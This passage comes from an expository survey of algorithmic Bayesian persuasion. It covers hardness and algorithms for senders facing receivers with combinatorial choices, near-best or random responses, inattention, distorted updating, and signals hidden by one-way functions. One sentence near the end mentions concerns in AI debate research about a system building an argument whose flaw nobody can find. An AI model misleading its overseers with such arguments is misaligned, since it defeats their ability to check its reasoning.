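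Many real signals have such structure. A medical laboratory can report how often its test is positive for people with and without a disease, and these two numbers are the whole likelihood table. The prosecutor's investigation was equally simple. If evidence has normally distributed errors, the posterior is usually a weighted average. Calculations for groups can be easy too. Hazła and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for groups in which everybody directly hears everyone who influences the people they hear, because no influence is then hidden from the listener. The calculations are also manageable if only a few people can influence each listener, however large the group is. Earlier work had already found an efficient method for cases where the evidence is normally distributed and people announce their exact beliefs.

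Receivers can also simplify signals for themselves. An investor who gets a 200-page disclosure could look only at whether reported profits rose, and use simulations to learn what that one fact implies. The investor loses the information in the rest of the disclosure, but only two signals remain, and Liu's sampling bound applies to the simplified signal. This only works if the investor picks an informative feature, and Liu's result implies that no fast method can always find one.

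Liu sees the theorems as a justification for economic models in which people reason imperfectly or must spend resources to process information. The theorems show that no feasible receiver can do exact Bayesian reasoning in every case. But they give no reason to prefer one alternative model over another, and they don't explain the mistakes people make when they are given the likelihoods. Experiments have found that people neglect prior probabilities even in problems with only a few numbers, where computing time cannot be the reason.

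Asymptotic results also give limited guidance about problems of a particular size. A polynomial-time selector could be too slow to use, and an exponential one could be fast enough for a program with 20 coin flips, which has only about a million possible strings. Liu suggests studying how often hard cases arise in economically realistic classes of programs, which is still unknown.

The objection is weakest when someone chooses the program deliberately. Tests designed to be informative often have structure that makes their signals easy to interpret, but a sender may want signals that are hard to interpret. Liu's theorems imply that every fast selector fails on some program, though they don't show that a sender could find such a program or would gain from using it. Liu also leaves open whether a sender could make a signal harder to interpret by rewriting the program while keeping every likelihood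 the same.

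## When the receiver cannot find the best action

A receiver who interprets a signal perfectly still has to choose an action. An investor who may hold any 5 of 100 stocks has about 75 million possible portfolios, and a driver crossing a city has far more possible routes. Some of these choices are easy despite the number of options, because a fast algorithm finds the best one. For others, such as choosing the most profitable load for a van, no known algorithm is both fast and always right.

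### Easy choices that are hard to influence

The investor's choice is easy if the return on a portfolio is the sum of the returns on its stocks. The investor ranks the stocks by expected return and takes the top five. The same greedy method works for a manager who picks one representative from each of several departments, or a company that chooses power lines to connect its customers without loops. Mathematicians call the constraints in these problems matroids. Under a matroid constraint, repeatedly taking the best item still allowed always gives the best total. Finding the quickest route is not a matroid problem, but it also has a fast algorithm.

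In *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, Fujii and Sakaue prove that the sender's problem is hard in all of these cases. Even if both sides' payoffs add up over the items, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the sender's optimum. When the receiver chooses a route and both sides want to minimise costs, it is NP-hard to stay within any constant multiple of the sender's lowest achievable cost.

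The reason is easiest to see when the receiver picks one item from each of many pairs. A single signal has to guide all of these choices, so each pair is like a separate receiver who hears a public announcement and decides whether to adopt a product. The two problems are equivalent, and Dughmi and Xu had already shown that public announcements are hard to optimise.

The sender's problem is easier when there are few states. With two states, the investor's belief is a single probability. As it moves from 0 to 1, each stock's expected return follows a straight line, and two lines cross at most once. A hundred stocks form 4,950 pairs, so the ranking changes at most 4,950 times. At most 4,951 of the 75 million portfolios can therefore ever be the best choice, which is few enough for a linear program. Fujii and Sakaue extend this to any matroid and any fixed number of states, as long as the receiver's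 payoffs avoid certain coincidences. But the bound grows quickly with the number of states, and for five states and 100 stocks it is on the order of $10^{16}$ portfolios.

This method fails for routes. Even with two states, the number of routes that are quickest at some belief can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the road network, so listing them takes too long.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole scheme

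Ordinary obedience requires a separate comparison for every pair of portfolios. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, studies a weaker requirement, which suits schemes that run as software. The user either adopts the software and follows everything it recommends, or abandons it and acts on the prior. Fujii and Sakaue apply the idea to a single receiver, such as an investor deciding whether to put money in a managed fund. A scheme is CCE-persuasive, a name that comes from "coarse correlated equilibrium", if

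$$\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\sum_S \pi(S\mid\omega)\,u(S,\omega)\ \ge\ C,\qquad C=\max_{S}\sum_\omega\mu_0(\omega)\,u(S,\omega),$$

where $S$ ranges over the allowed portfolios. The left side is the receiver's expected payoff from always following the scheme, and $C$ is the best expected payoff without any information.

The receiver has to give up the freedom to react to individual recommendations. Suppose one of two funds will pay 1 and the other nothing, with equal probability, and a third product never pays the investor anything but earns the adviser a commission. Under ordinary obedience, the adviser can never recommend the third product. Under the weaker condition, the adviser can recommend the winning fund half the time and the worthless product the other half. The investor expects 1/2, the same as from picking a fund blindly, so the scheme qualifies. But whenever the adviser recommends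 the worthless product, the investor would do better to ignore the advice and pick either fund. (With one receiver and only two actions, the two conditions coincide, so the weaker one would not help the prosecutor.)

In return, the sender's problem becomes much easier. With only one constraint, the sender can put a single weight $y$ on the receiver's payoff and, in each state, find the action that maximises $v + y\,u$. If payoffs add up over items, the greedy algorithm finds this action for matroids and a shortest-path algorithm finds it for routes. Fujii and Sakaue show that the sender can then get arbitrarily close to the best CCE-persuasive scheme in polynomial time. If the sender's payoff has diminishing returns instead, the algorithm for matroids still guarantees a fraction arbitrarily close to $1-1/e$ of the best scheme's payoff.

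The weaker condition doesn't always make the problem easy. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) applies a similar condition to receivers who play a sequential game with one another. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two receivers but proves the problem NP-hard for three or more.

### Advice the receiver cannot check

Packing a van is a knapsack problem, the problem of finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, so a receiver with limited computing power may be unable to check that a recommended load is the best one, as ordinary obedience requires. The weaker condition is no easier to check, because computing $C$ also means solving a knapsack problem.

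The receiver can still add up the profit from a recommended load and compare it with the best load they can find themselves. This suggests that obedience could mean, in practice, that the receiver knows of nothing better. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) uses similar reasoning for auctions in which finding the best allocation is too hard. Bidders can sometimes gain by lying, because a false bid can lead the auctioneer's imperfect algorithm to a better allocation. The paper's auction lets a bidder bid truthfully and submit the lie separately as an appeal. The auctioneer runs the algorithm with the truthful bid and with the appeal, then keeps the better result. Bidders then have a good reason to be truthful, even though nobody has shown that the allocation is the best possible.

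A recommendation can therefore supply computation as well as information. Suppose a market trader's van holds 10 crates, and the trader must take all or none of each consignment:

| Consignment | Crates | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 6 | 12 |
| Wine | 5 | 9 |
| Olive oil | 5 | 8 |
| Honey | 3 | 2 |
| Umbrellas | 7 | 13 if it rains, 3 if it is dry |
| Sun hats | 7 | 3 if it rains, 13 if it is dry |

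Rain and dry weather are equally likely. The trader loads the van in order of expected profit per crate, skipping anything that doesn't fit. Cheese goes in first, and then only honey fits, for a profit of 14. The wholesaler has a reliable forecast and earns commission only on umbrellas and hats. It therefore recommends honey with either umbrellas or hats, whichever suits the weather. The trader earns 15 by following this advice. The best load is wine and olive oil, which earns 17 in any weather.

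Neither part of the advice would help the trader on its own. A trader who knew it would rain would still load cheese first, because umbrellas earn only about 1.86 per crate and cheese earns 2. Without the forecast, umbrellas and honey would earn 10 on average. A trader who could solve the knapsack problem would reject the wholesaler's scheme, since $C$ is 17, but this trader compares 15 with 14 and accepts. Swapping one consignment for another doesn't improve the recommended load, so the trader would have to empty the van and start again to find the best one. Trying every combination is easy with six consignments but not with 60.

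People behave somewhat like this trader. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight small knapsack problems. Participants tended to start with the items with the highest ratio of value to weight, then look for improvements. They found the optimum in 37.4 percent of attempts, apparently without realising it. But their solutions were worth 97.4 percent of the optimum on average, compared with 85.3 percent for randomly filled knapsacks. Perfect advice would have raised the average value by less than 3 percent, so a sender can add little by solving problems of this size for the receiver. The trader's rule, at 14 out of 17, does much worse than these participants.

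### What a limited chooser can rationally do

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies how someone limited to polynomial time can make many risky decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of hundreds of assets. Suppose this person's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function that treats all the decisions alike. Camara proves that, unless P equals NP, the choices must be equivalent to narrow choice bracketing, which means making each decision separately and ignoring how the risks combine.

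Bracketing can greatly reduce someone's expected payoff. Suppose someone values a total income of $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$ and has 98 decisions to make. Each decision offers a choice between two bets that pay 1 if they win. The shared bet wins with probability 2 percent, on an event that is the same for every decision. The separate bet wins with probability 1 percent, on a different event for each decision. No two of these events can happen together. Someone who considers each decision alone takes the shared bet every time, because it is twice as likely to win. Their expected payoff is $0.02\times\sqrt{98}$, or about 0.2. A greedy rule that takes earlier choices into account picks the shared bet once and then 97 separate ones, for an expected payoff of 0.99, which is the best possible.

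Camara shows that the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the optimum if extra income never hurts and has diminishing returns. But its choices violate the axioms of expected utility, so an economist observing them might call them irrational. Camara's main theorem is that, for objectives such as $\sqrt{x}$, no polynomial-time rule that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum as the number of decisions grows. The theorem's stated assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in NP, even with a short hint that depends only on the input's length. But the proof also uses an earlier theorem in the same work, which assumes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for algorithms with such hints. The algorithms that refuted ETH in 2026 use no hints, so they refute this version too. The proof needs only a much weaker form of the earlier theorem,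 so it can probably be repaired.

Camara also points out that someone with two fast rules can run both and keep whichever choice has the higher expected payoff. A receiver can do the same with advice, comparing it with their own choice and taking the better of the two. If they calculate both expected payoffs correctly, they never do worse than with their own rule, whatever the sender's motives. The guarantee of one half doesn't extend to the trader, whose consignments compete for space, but the trader can still make this comparison.

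### Receivers who plan ahead

A driver who consults an app at every junction makes a sequence of choices, and each turn affects what advice will be useful later. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) study a game of this kind in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*. At each step the sender sees new information, such as the state of the traffic, and gives advice. The receiver's action then determines the next position, perhaps with some randomness.

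If the receiver cares only about the immediate payoff, the sender can compute the best scheme in polynomial time. A receiver who plans ahead is harder to influence, because good advice in one place makes that place more attractive. In one example, the receiver earns 1 at the first stop by guessing a hidden fact correctly. The receiver can then go back there or continue to a final stop, which the sender prefers. If the sender reveals the fact each time, a short-sighted receiver continues and the sender gets 6. A far-sighted receiver keeps returning for more advice, and the sender gets only 4/3.

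Gan and colleagues first consider memoryless schemes, in which the advice depends only on the current position and the sender's latest information. Let $\lambda$ be the number of positions at which the sender has private information. They prove that, against a far-sighted receiver, it is NP-hard to guarantee much more than a fraction $1/\lambda$ of the best memoryless payoff.

The sender can avoid this difficulty by threatening to stop giving advice for good if the receiver ever disobeys. In the example, this restores the payoff of 6. In general, it guarantees the sender at least as much as they could get from a receiver who plans ahead but expects no further advice, and the sender's best scheme for that receiver is easy to compute. Other schemes with memory may do better than the threat, but the best scheme that remembers any fixed number of steps is still hard to approximate.

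The sender's computational problem turns out to be easier when the advice can depend on the whole history of a game with $H$ steps, as in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023). Markov decision processes (MDPs) are the standard model of decisions in which each action affects the next situation. History matters because the sender may have to reward a receiver for giving up a good opportunity earlier. A memoryless scheme has to treat this receiver the same as one who reached the same position without giving up anything.

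The obstacle is the number of histories. With ten positions, ten actions and 20 steps, there are $10^{39}$ of them. Bernasconi and colleagues replace the history with a single number, a promise $z$ about how much the receiver can expect to earn from now on by following the advice. After each step the sender makes a new promise $z'$, which can depend on the recommended action and the next position. The sender keeps the promises if, at every step,

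$$\mathbb{E}[\,r+z'\,]\ \ge\ z,$$

where $r$ is the receiver's immediate payoff. A receiver who disobeys gets no more advice. Let $W$ be the most they can then expect to earn from the next position onwards. If the sender keeps the promises, the receiver does best to follow a recommendation $a$ when, for every alternative $a'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(a)+z'\mid a\,]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\,r(a')+W(a')\mid a\,].$$

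A receiver who trusts the promises therefore has to look only one step ahead. The sender loses nothing by using schemes of this form.

The algorithm in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* rounds the promises to a grid and works backwards from the last step. The receiver loses at most $\varepsilon$ by obeying, and the sender's expected payoff is at least that of the best exactly obedient scheme. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. For the 20-step game, with payoffs between 0 and 1 at each step and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the grid has 8,001 possible promises in place of the $10^{39}$ histories.

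If the receiver won't accept even a small loss, the sender can accept one instead. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute exactly obedient schemes that come within $\varepsilon$ of the sender's optimum, also in polynomial time. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) finds that history-dependent policies also make the problem tractable when a principal offers a far-sighted agent a contract. The 2023 algorithm requires that, after every step, both sides learn what happened. Without that condition the problem is PSPACE-hard, even if the sender observes everything at every step.

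## Receivers who respond imperfectly or update without Bayes' rule

We saw that a judge's small error about the prior can cut the prosecutor's conviction rate from 60 percent to zero. The same happens if the judge dislikes convicting slightly more than the prosecutor thinks. Optimal schemes are often this fragile because the sender usually gains by giving the receiver just enough reason to obey.

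Economists and computer scientists have studied several kinds of receiver who make mistakes. The models below all describe the mistakes directly instead of limiting the receiver's running time, and they differ in how much the sender knows about the mistakes.

### Actions that are nearly best

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, let the receiver take any action whose expected payoff is less than $\delta$ below the best one. The sender knows the prior, both sides' payoffs and $\delta$, but not which of these actions the receiver will take, and so plans for the worst. If $A_\delta(s)$ is the set of nearly best actions after signal $s$, the sender maximises

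$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\min_{a\in A_\delta(s)}\mathbb{E}[v(a,\omega)\mid s].$$

Plain recommendations can do badly here. Yang and Zhang's example has two actions and three states, which we can picture as a game of guessing which of two cups hides a coin. The coin is equally likely to be under either cup, except that with a tiny probability there is no coin. The receiver guesses left or right, and the sender and receiver each get 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The tolerance $\delta$ is 1, so the receiver rules out a guess only when certain that the coin is under the other cup.

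With three signals, "left", "right" and "no coin", the sender gets almost 1. With only two recommendations, the sender must send at least one of them when there is no coin. If that one is "left", the receiver can no longer be certain that guessing "right" would lose a full unit of payoff, and may guess "right". The sender's guaranteed payoff falls to about 1/2. The tolerance in this example is extreme, since it equals the whole range of payoffs.

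In the standard model, merging "left" and "no coin" would be harmless, because guessing left is a best response to both. Here the merger enlarges the set of nearly best actions, so the revelation principle fails.

Yang and Zhang's solution is to label each signal with a pair $(A,b)$, where $b$ is the receiver's best action and $A$ is the whole set of nearly best ones. The sender can safely merge two signals with the same label. The set $A$ stays the same, and a receiver who could have chosen a different bad action after each signal now has to choose one for both. The best scheme solves a linear program in which $x(A,b)$ is the payoff that the sender can count on from each signal:

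$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{(A,b)} x(A,b)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(A,b\mid\omega)\,v(a,\omega)\ \ge\ x(A,b) && \text{for } a\in A,\\
& \sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(A,b\mid\omega)\,[u(b,\omega)-u(a,\omega)]\ \ge\ 0 && \text{for } a\in A,\\
& \sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(A,b\mid\omega)\,[u(b,\omega)-u(a,\omega)-\delta]\ \ge\ 0 && \text{for } a\notin A,
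\end{aligned}$$

with the signal probabilities in each state adding up to 1. The program doesn't check that every action in $A$ really is nearly best. It doesn't need to, because an unnecessary action in $A$ can only make the sender's estimate too pessimistic.

With $n$ actions there are $n2^{n-1}$ labels, which is 5,120 for ten actions but about 16 billion for 30. The program is practical only when there are few actions or few states. With few states, most labels don't correspond to any possible belief, and Yang and Zhang find the useful ones by starting from the label at the prior and changing one action at a time.

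When there are many states and many actions, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a list of $n$ integers that sum to zero has a subset of exactly $n/2$ integers that also sum to zero. Each integer becomes a state. Some actions hurt the sender and tempt the receiver whenever any state has a probability above $2/n$. Others tempt the receiver whenever their state is possible, and hurt the sender if its probability is below $2/n$. A good signal must therefore leave exactly $n/2$ states possible, all equally likely. Two further actions let the receiver profit at the sender's expense unless the integers for those states sum to zero.

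Yang and Zhang also give an algorithm that comes within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of the sender's optimum in quasi-polynomial time. It groups beliefs into cells where the sender's payoffs are nearly constant, but uses the receiver's exact payoffs because a tiny error in them could change which actions are acceptable.

### When small mistakes cost little

If the tolerance is small, a sender can often avoid this difficulty by adding some slack to the standard scheme. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, assume that the receiver has a single best action in every state, and that every action is the single best one in some state. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest margin by which the best action beats another in any state, and let $\mu_{\min}$ be the probability of the least likely state. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the sender can guarantee the standard optimum minus

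$$\frac{\delta}{\mu_{\min}\,\Delta},$$

provided that this ratio is below 1. To do so, the sender uses the standard scheme most of the time, but with a small probability recommends whatever is truly best for the receiver. Every recommendation then beats the alternatives by more than $\delta$.

The prosecutor can return $g$ for 40 percent of innocent defendants instead of about 43 percent. The probability of guilt after $g$ rises to 51.7 percent, and the conviction rate falls only to 58 percent. The judge now convicts even with a tolerance of 0.03, or after misremembering the prior as 29 percent. For this tolerance, Chen and Lin's formula gives an upper bound of 0.1 on the loss, five times the 0.02 that the prosecutor gives up. The same formula bounds the sender's gain when all the receiver's mistakes favour the sender.

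Without the condition on the receiver's payoffs, the sender can lose everything. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the receiver gets 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 if the receiver leaves the umbrella at home on a dry day. In the standard model, an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so a forecast that reveals the weather earns the sender 1/2. But carrying the umbrella never lowers the receiver's payoff, so a receiver might always carry it, and the sender would then get 0 whatever the forecast.

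### Small errors about what the receiver wants

The sender may also be slightly wrong about the receiver's payoffs. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) suppose that the sender knows each payoff only to within a small interval and has no probabilities for the values inside it.

In their example, a job applicant is qualified with probability 1/2 and chooses who will write references. The applicant's payoff is 1 from a long contract, 0.1 from a short one and 0 from rejection. The recruiter rejects unqualified applicants and is almost indifferent between giving a qualified applicant the long or the short contract. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent, full disclosure earns the applicant 0.5. If the recruiter prefers the short contract even slightly, the long contract is not the best choice at any belief, and the applicant can get at most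 about 0.07.

A sender who doesn't know which case applies could maximise the worst-case payoff by giving up on the long contract and pooling some unqualified applicants with the qualified ones, which guarantees 0.07. Full disclosure guarantees only 0.05, but it earns 0.5 if the recruiter prefers the long contract. A sender who wants to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best payoff possible in hindsight, would therefore prefer full disclosure.

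Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky prove that four properties always occur together: small changes in the receiver's payoffs change the sender's best payoff only slightly, a sender who plans for the worst case gets nearly the standard optimum, so does one who minimises regret, and the optimum doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties. Leaving aside actions that are identical for the receiver, these properties hold exactly when some optimal scheme uses only actions that are each best over a full-dimensional region of beliefs. Conviction meets this condition because it is best at every belief above one half, but the long contract doesn't, because it at most ties for best, and only when the receiver is certain the applicant is qualified.

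A problem would have zero chance of being fragile if the receiver's payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but real payoffs are not random draws. A clerk whose superiors punish only mistaken approvals may approve applications only when certain, like the recruiter. An investor choosing between shares and a loan may find a half-and-half deal exactly as good as either one at the point where the two tie. No single level of accuracy works for every problem, because some robust problems are arbitrarily close to fragile ones.

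### Random mistakes

In the quantal response model, the receiver makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If $d$ is the expected gain from convicting instead of acquitting, the judge convicts with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda d}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the judge chooses each action with equal probability, and as $\lambda$ grows the judge approaches a best response. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, Feng, Ho and Tang (2022) study this receiver when there are two actions, at first assuming that the sender knows $\lambda$.

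When $\lambda = 10$, a judge who sees $g$ under the standard scheme is indifferent and convicts half the time, so the conviction rate is 30 percent, no better than under full disclosure. The prosecutor does best by returning $g$ for only about 26 percent of innocent defendants, which raises the probability of guilt after $g$ to 62 percent and the conviction rate to 44 percent. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the optimal scheme reveals less to a more rational receiver.

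For such senders, the best scheme always has a simple form called censorship, which pools the states most favourable to the sender's preferred action into one signal and reveals each of the others. Pooling the unfavourable states into a second signal would make no difference with a fully rational receiver, who would never take the action in any of them, but it can matter a lot with an erratic one. Suppose $\lambda = 3$ and the action lowers the receiver's payoff by 1 in one bad state and by 3 in another, equally likely one. The receiver mistakenly takes the action about 2.4 percent of the time on average if the sender reveals the state, but only about 0.25 percent of the time if the sender pools the two. With $m$ states, a scheme that sends only two recommendations can lose a factor of order $m$.

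A sender who doesn't know $\lambda$ can use the censorship scheme designed for a fully rational receiver and still get at least half of the optimum, whatever $\lambda$ is. But if the sender's payoff also depends on the state, no scheme can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for every $\lambda$, even with two states.

Chen and Lin's result also applies here because a quantal receiver usually takes a nearly best action. But for the prosecutor, it gives no useful guarantee at $\lambda = 10$ and still allows a loss of about 0.19 at $\lambda = 100$.

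### Receivers who fear bad outcomes

A cautious receiver may care more about the worst outcomes than about the average. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (Chen, 2026) models this with conditional value-at-risk, the average payoff in the worst fraction $r$ of cases. The sender knows $r$ and the receiver's payoffs.

Merging signals can fail here as well. Suppose a fund judges an investment by its average return in the worst half of cases, and the alternative is a safe return of 3.5. After one signal, the investment is certain to return 4. After another, it returns 0 with probability 1/4 and 8 with probability 3/4, so the average in the worst half is also 4. The fund invests after either signal. But if the two signals are equally likely and the sender merges them, the worst half consists of one quarter 0s and three quarters 4s. Its average is only 3, so the fund prefers the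 safe return.

Chen's remedy resembles Yang and Zhang's, but needs far fewer labels. For each action, the receiver's valuation is the largest of at most $m$ linear functions of the belief, where $m$ is the number of states. Each signal is labelled with an action and the linear function that gives that action's value. Signals with the same label can be merged safely, so $n$ actions need at most $nm$ labels, and a linear program finds the exact optimum in polynomial time.

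The same method works for any risk preference of this form if the input lists all the linear functions. But a short description can stand for an enormous list, such as one function for every clique of a given size in a graph. Chen proves that the sender's problem is then NP-hard, even with two actions and a short list of equally likely states. The difficulty comes from searching the enormous list rather than from risk aversion itself, and a receiver with such preferences might struggle to evaluate even one action. If the valuation depends smoothly on a set of averages that the algorithm can check efficiently, an approximate method finds schemes that the receiver can follow while losing at most $\varepsilon$.

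### Receivers who may not look

As we saw, the prosecutor's optimal investigation makes the judge no more accurate than acquitting everyone would. A judge who finds reading the report even a slight effort should therefore skip it and acquit everyone. Suppose the judge finds reading worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by at least $\kappa$, and the prosecutor knows this. The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is then $0.6-\kappa$, for $\kappa$ up to 0.3. When $\kappa$ is 0.05, the conviction rate falls from 60 to 55 percent and the share of correct verdicts rises from 70 to 75 percent.

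*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) studies a more general version. The receiver sees how the sender will generate the signal, then chooses how much effort to put into seeing the result. More effort makes seeing it more likely. The sender knows only the distribution of the receiver's attention costs and outside options. In this model, a menu with a different scheme for each type of receiver is no better than a single well-chosen scheme.

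If the outside option has a distribution with one peak, the sender does best to reveal every state below some threshold and pool those above it. Dall'Ara finds that, among schemes of this form, the sender provides more information when attention has a small cost than when it is free, because the receiver needs a good enough reason to pay attention.

### Distorted beliefs

The receivers discussed so far correctly interpret any signal they look at. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies receivers who update by rules other than Bayes' rule. The sender still updates by Bayes' rule and knows the receiver's rule.

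A receiver's updating rule systematically distorts beliefs if there is a fixed function $D$, which may depend on the prior, such that a receiver who should believe $\mu$ always believes $D(\mu)$ instead. The sender can still use a payoff graph in this case, by plotting the payoff from the receiver's response to $D(\mu)$ against the correct belief $\mu$. The smallest concave function on or above this graph again gives the best achievable payoff at the prior. De Clippel and Zhang show that a rule systematically distorts beliefs exactly when the receiver's belief depends only on the relative likelihoods of the observed signal in the different states, and not on which other signals were possible.

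One such rule describes a judge who under-reacts to evidence. The judge moves only a fraction $w$ of the way from the prior to the correct posterior:

$$D(\mu) = (1-w)\,\mu_0 + w\,\mu.$$

With a prior of 0.3, the judge convicts if $0.3 + w(\mu - 0.3) \ge 0.5$, so the correct probability of guilt, $\mu$, must be at least $0.3 + 0.2/w$. The prosecutor does best when the signal that leads to conviction raises $\mu$ exactly to this threshold, which makes the conviction rate 0.3 divided by the threshold.

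| Fraction $w$ | Correct probability of guilt needed | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 42.9% | 87.1% |
| 2/7 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| below 2/7 | out of reach | 0% | 70% |

A more stubborn judge reaches better verdicts as long as $w$ is at least 2/7, because the prosecutor has to supply better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar effect for a consumer who is biased against a product. If $w$ is below 2/7, the judge acquits even after conclusive proof of guilt.

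That last result assumes the prosecutor can present the evidence only once. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) allows the sender to send several signals in turn, and assumes that repeating the same information eventually brings the receiver to the correct belief. A judge with $w = 1/4$ moves from 30 percent to 47.5 percent after seeing conclusive proof, and to about 61 percent after seeing it again.

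Other distortions help the prosecutor. In a common formula, the receiver's belief in each state is proportional to $\pi(s\mid\omega)^{\beta}\mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = \beta = 1$ is Bayes' rule. A judge with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$ partly neglects the prior. The prosecutor can then return $g$ for 65 percent of innocent defendants and get a conviction rate of 76 percent. Only 54 percent of the verdicts are correct, fewer than if the judge acquitted everybody.

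A judge with correlation neglect treats copies of the same evidence as independent. Suppose ten experts all report the result of one test, which is positive for every guilty defendant and for 91 percent of innocent ones. The judge multiplies the ten likelihoods and convicts after every positive result, so the conviction rate is about 94 percent. Correlation neglect is not a systematic distortion, and the graph fails here, because the judge's belief depends on how many times the evidence appears as well as on what it implies. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof that with enough copies a sender can get close to the highest possible payoff.

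Recommendations are enough for some distorted receivers but not for others. They suffice if $D$ maps every mixture of two beliefs to a mixture of their distorted versions, as under-reaction does. With three or more states, the formula with exponents does not meet this condition unless $\beta = 1$. Even when the condition fails, the sender never needs more signals than there are states.

Under-reaction hurts a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, as it hurts the prosecutor, but it can help a sender who also cares about the state. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, a sender called Abe wants a manager to choose him for a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gets 1 if he runs a good project and −2 if he runs a bad one. If the manager's probability that the project is good rises above 4/5, the manager will choose Bob instead. With a Bayesian manager, Abe can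 raise this probability to at most 4/5 and still be chosen, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.25. A manager who moves only 90 percent of the way to the correct belief reaches 4/5 when the correct probability is 5/6. Abe can therefore screen out more bad projects without losing the job to Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.3.

More generally, for any two different updating rules with invertible distortions, each is better for the sender in some problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) points out that an AI system optimised for a single assumed rule therefore has no general guarantee of doing well with people who update differently.

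If the sender doesn't know how strongly the receiver under-reacts, overestimating the under-reaction does much less harm than underestimating it. If the prosecutor assumes $w = 0.5$ when the truth is 0.8, the conviction rate is 42.9 percent instead of 54.5 percent. If the prosecutor assumes 0.8 when the truth is 0.5, the judge never convicts.

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use this asymmetry to learn $w$ over many cases with the same judge. The sender starts with a cautious guess and raises it in small steps until the judge refuses to convict after $g$. The sender then returns to the last guess that worked and continues with a smaller step, the square of the previous one. Each step size leads to at most one refusal, and six step sizes are enough for a million cases, whereas repeatedly halving the range of possible values could lead to about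 20 refusals. Over $T$ cases, the total loss compared with a sender who knew $w$ from the start grows in proportion to $\log\log T$, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth.

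## What a sender gains from greater computing power

A sender can tell a receiver the whole truth in a form that the receiver cannot use. The simplest way is to apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A standard candidate raises a fixed number to the power $x$ and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. With the number 2 and the prime 11, it rearranges the numbers from 1 to 10:

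| $x$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Anyone can recover $x$ from $f(x)$ by looking through the table. If the prime has a thousand digits, computing $f(x)$ is still quick, but no known method recovers $x$ quickly on an ordinary computer. An unbounded receiver learns exactly as much from $f(x)$ as from $x$, because each output comes from only one input.

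A one-way function only guarantees that $x$ as a whole is hard to recover. Here, $f(x)$ still reveals whether $x$ is even. The even inputs give 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1, which are the remainders of square numbers, and a fast test can identify those. A receiver who only needs to know whether $x$ is even can therefore use $f(x)$. To make the signal useless, the sender has to hide the fact that the receiver's decision depends on.

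Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, gives an example in which a receiver's computing power limits what it can learn from a signal. Let $x$ be a string of $n$ random bits, and let $f$ be a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that maps the set of $n$-bit strings one-to-one onto itself. The receiver is later given a random set of positions and asked whether $x$ has an odd number of ones there. A receiver who has $x$ can count them, but one who has only $f(x)$ cannot do appreciably better than guessing with any polynomial-time method. The proof uses a 1989 theorem by Goldreich and Levin and assumes that one-way permutations exist.

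The sender can do this even if its computer is no faster than the receiver's, because it can choose $x$ first and then compute $f(x)$. Its advantage comes from building a problem around a known answer. Researchers who study AI debate worry about a similar asymmetry, in which a system constructs an argument whose flaw nobody else can find.

### Ranking signals for a limited receiver

Economists compare signals using a ranking that David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s. One signal ranks at least as high as another if every Bayesian does at least as well with it, whatever their prior and payoffs. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when processing the first signal, perhaps with added noise, can produce the second. Since $x$ and $f(x)$ can each be produced from the other, they rank equally.

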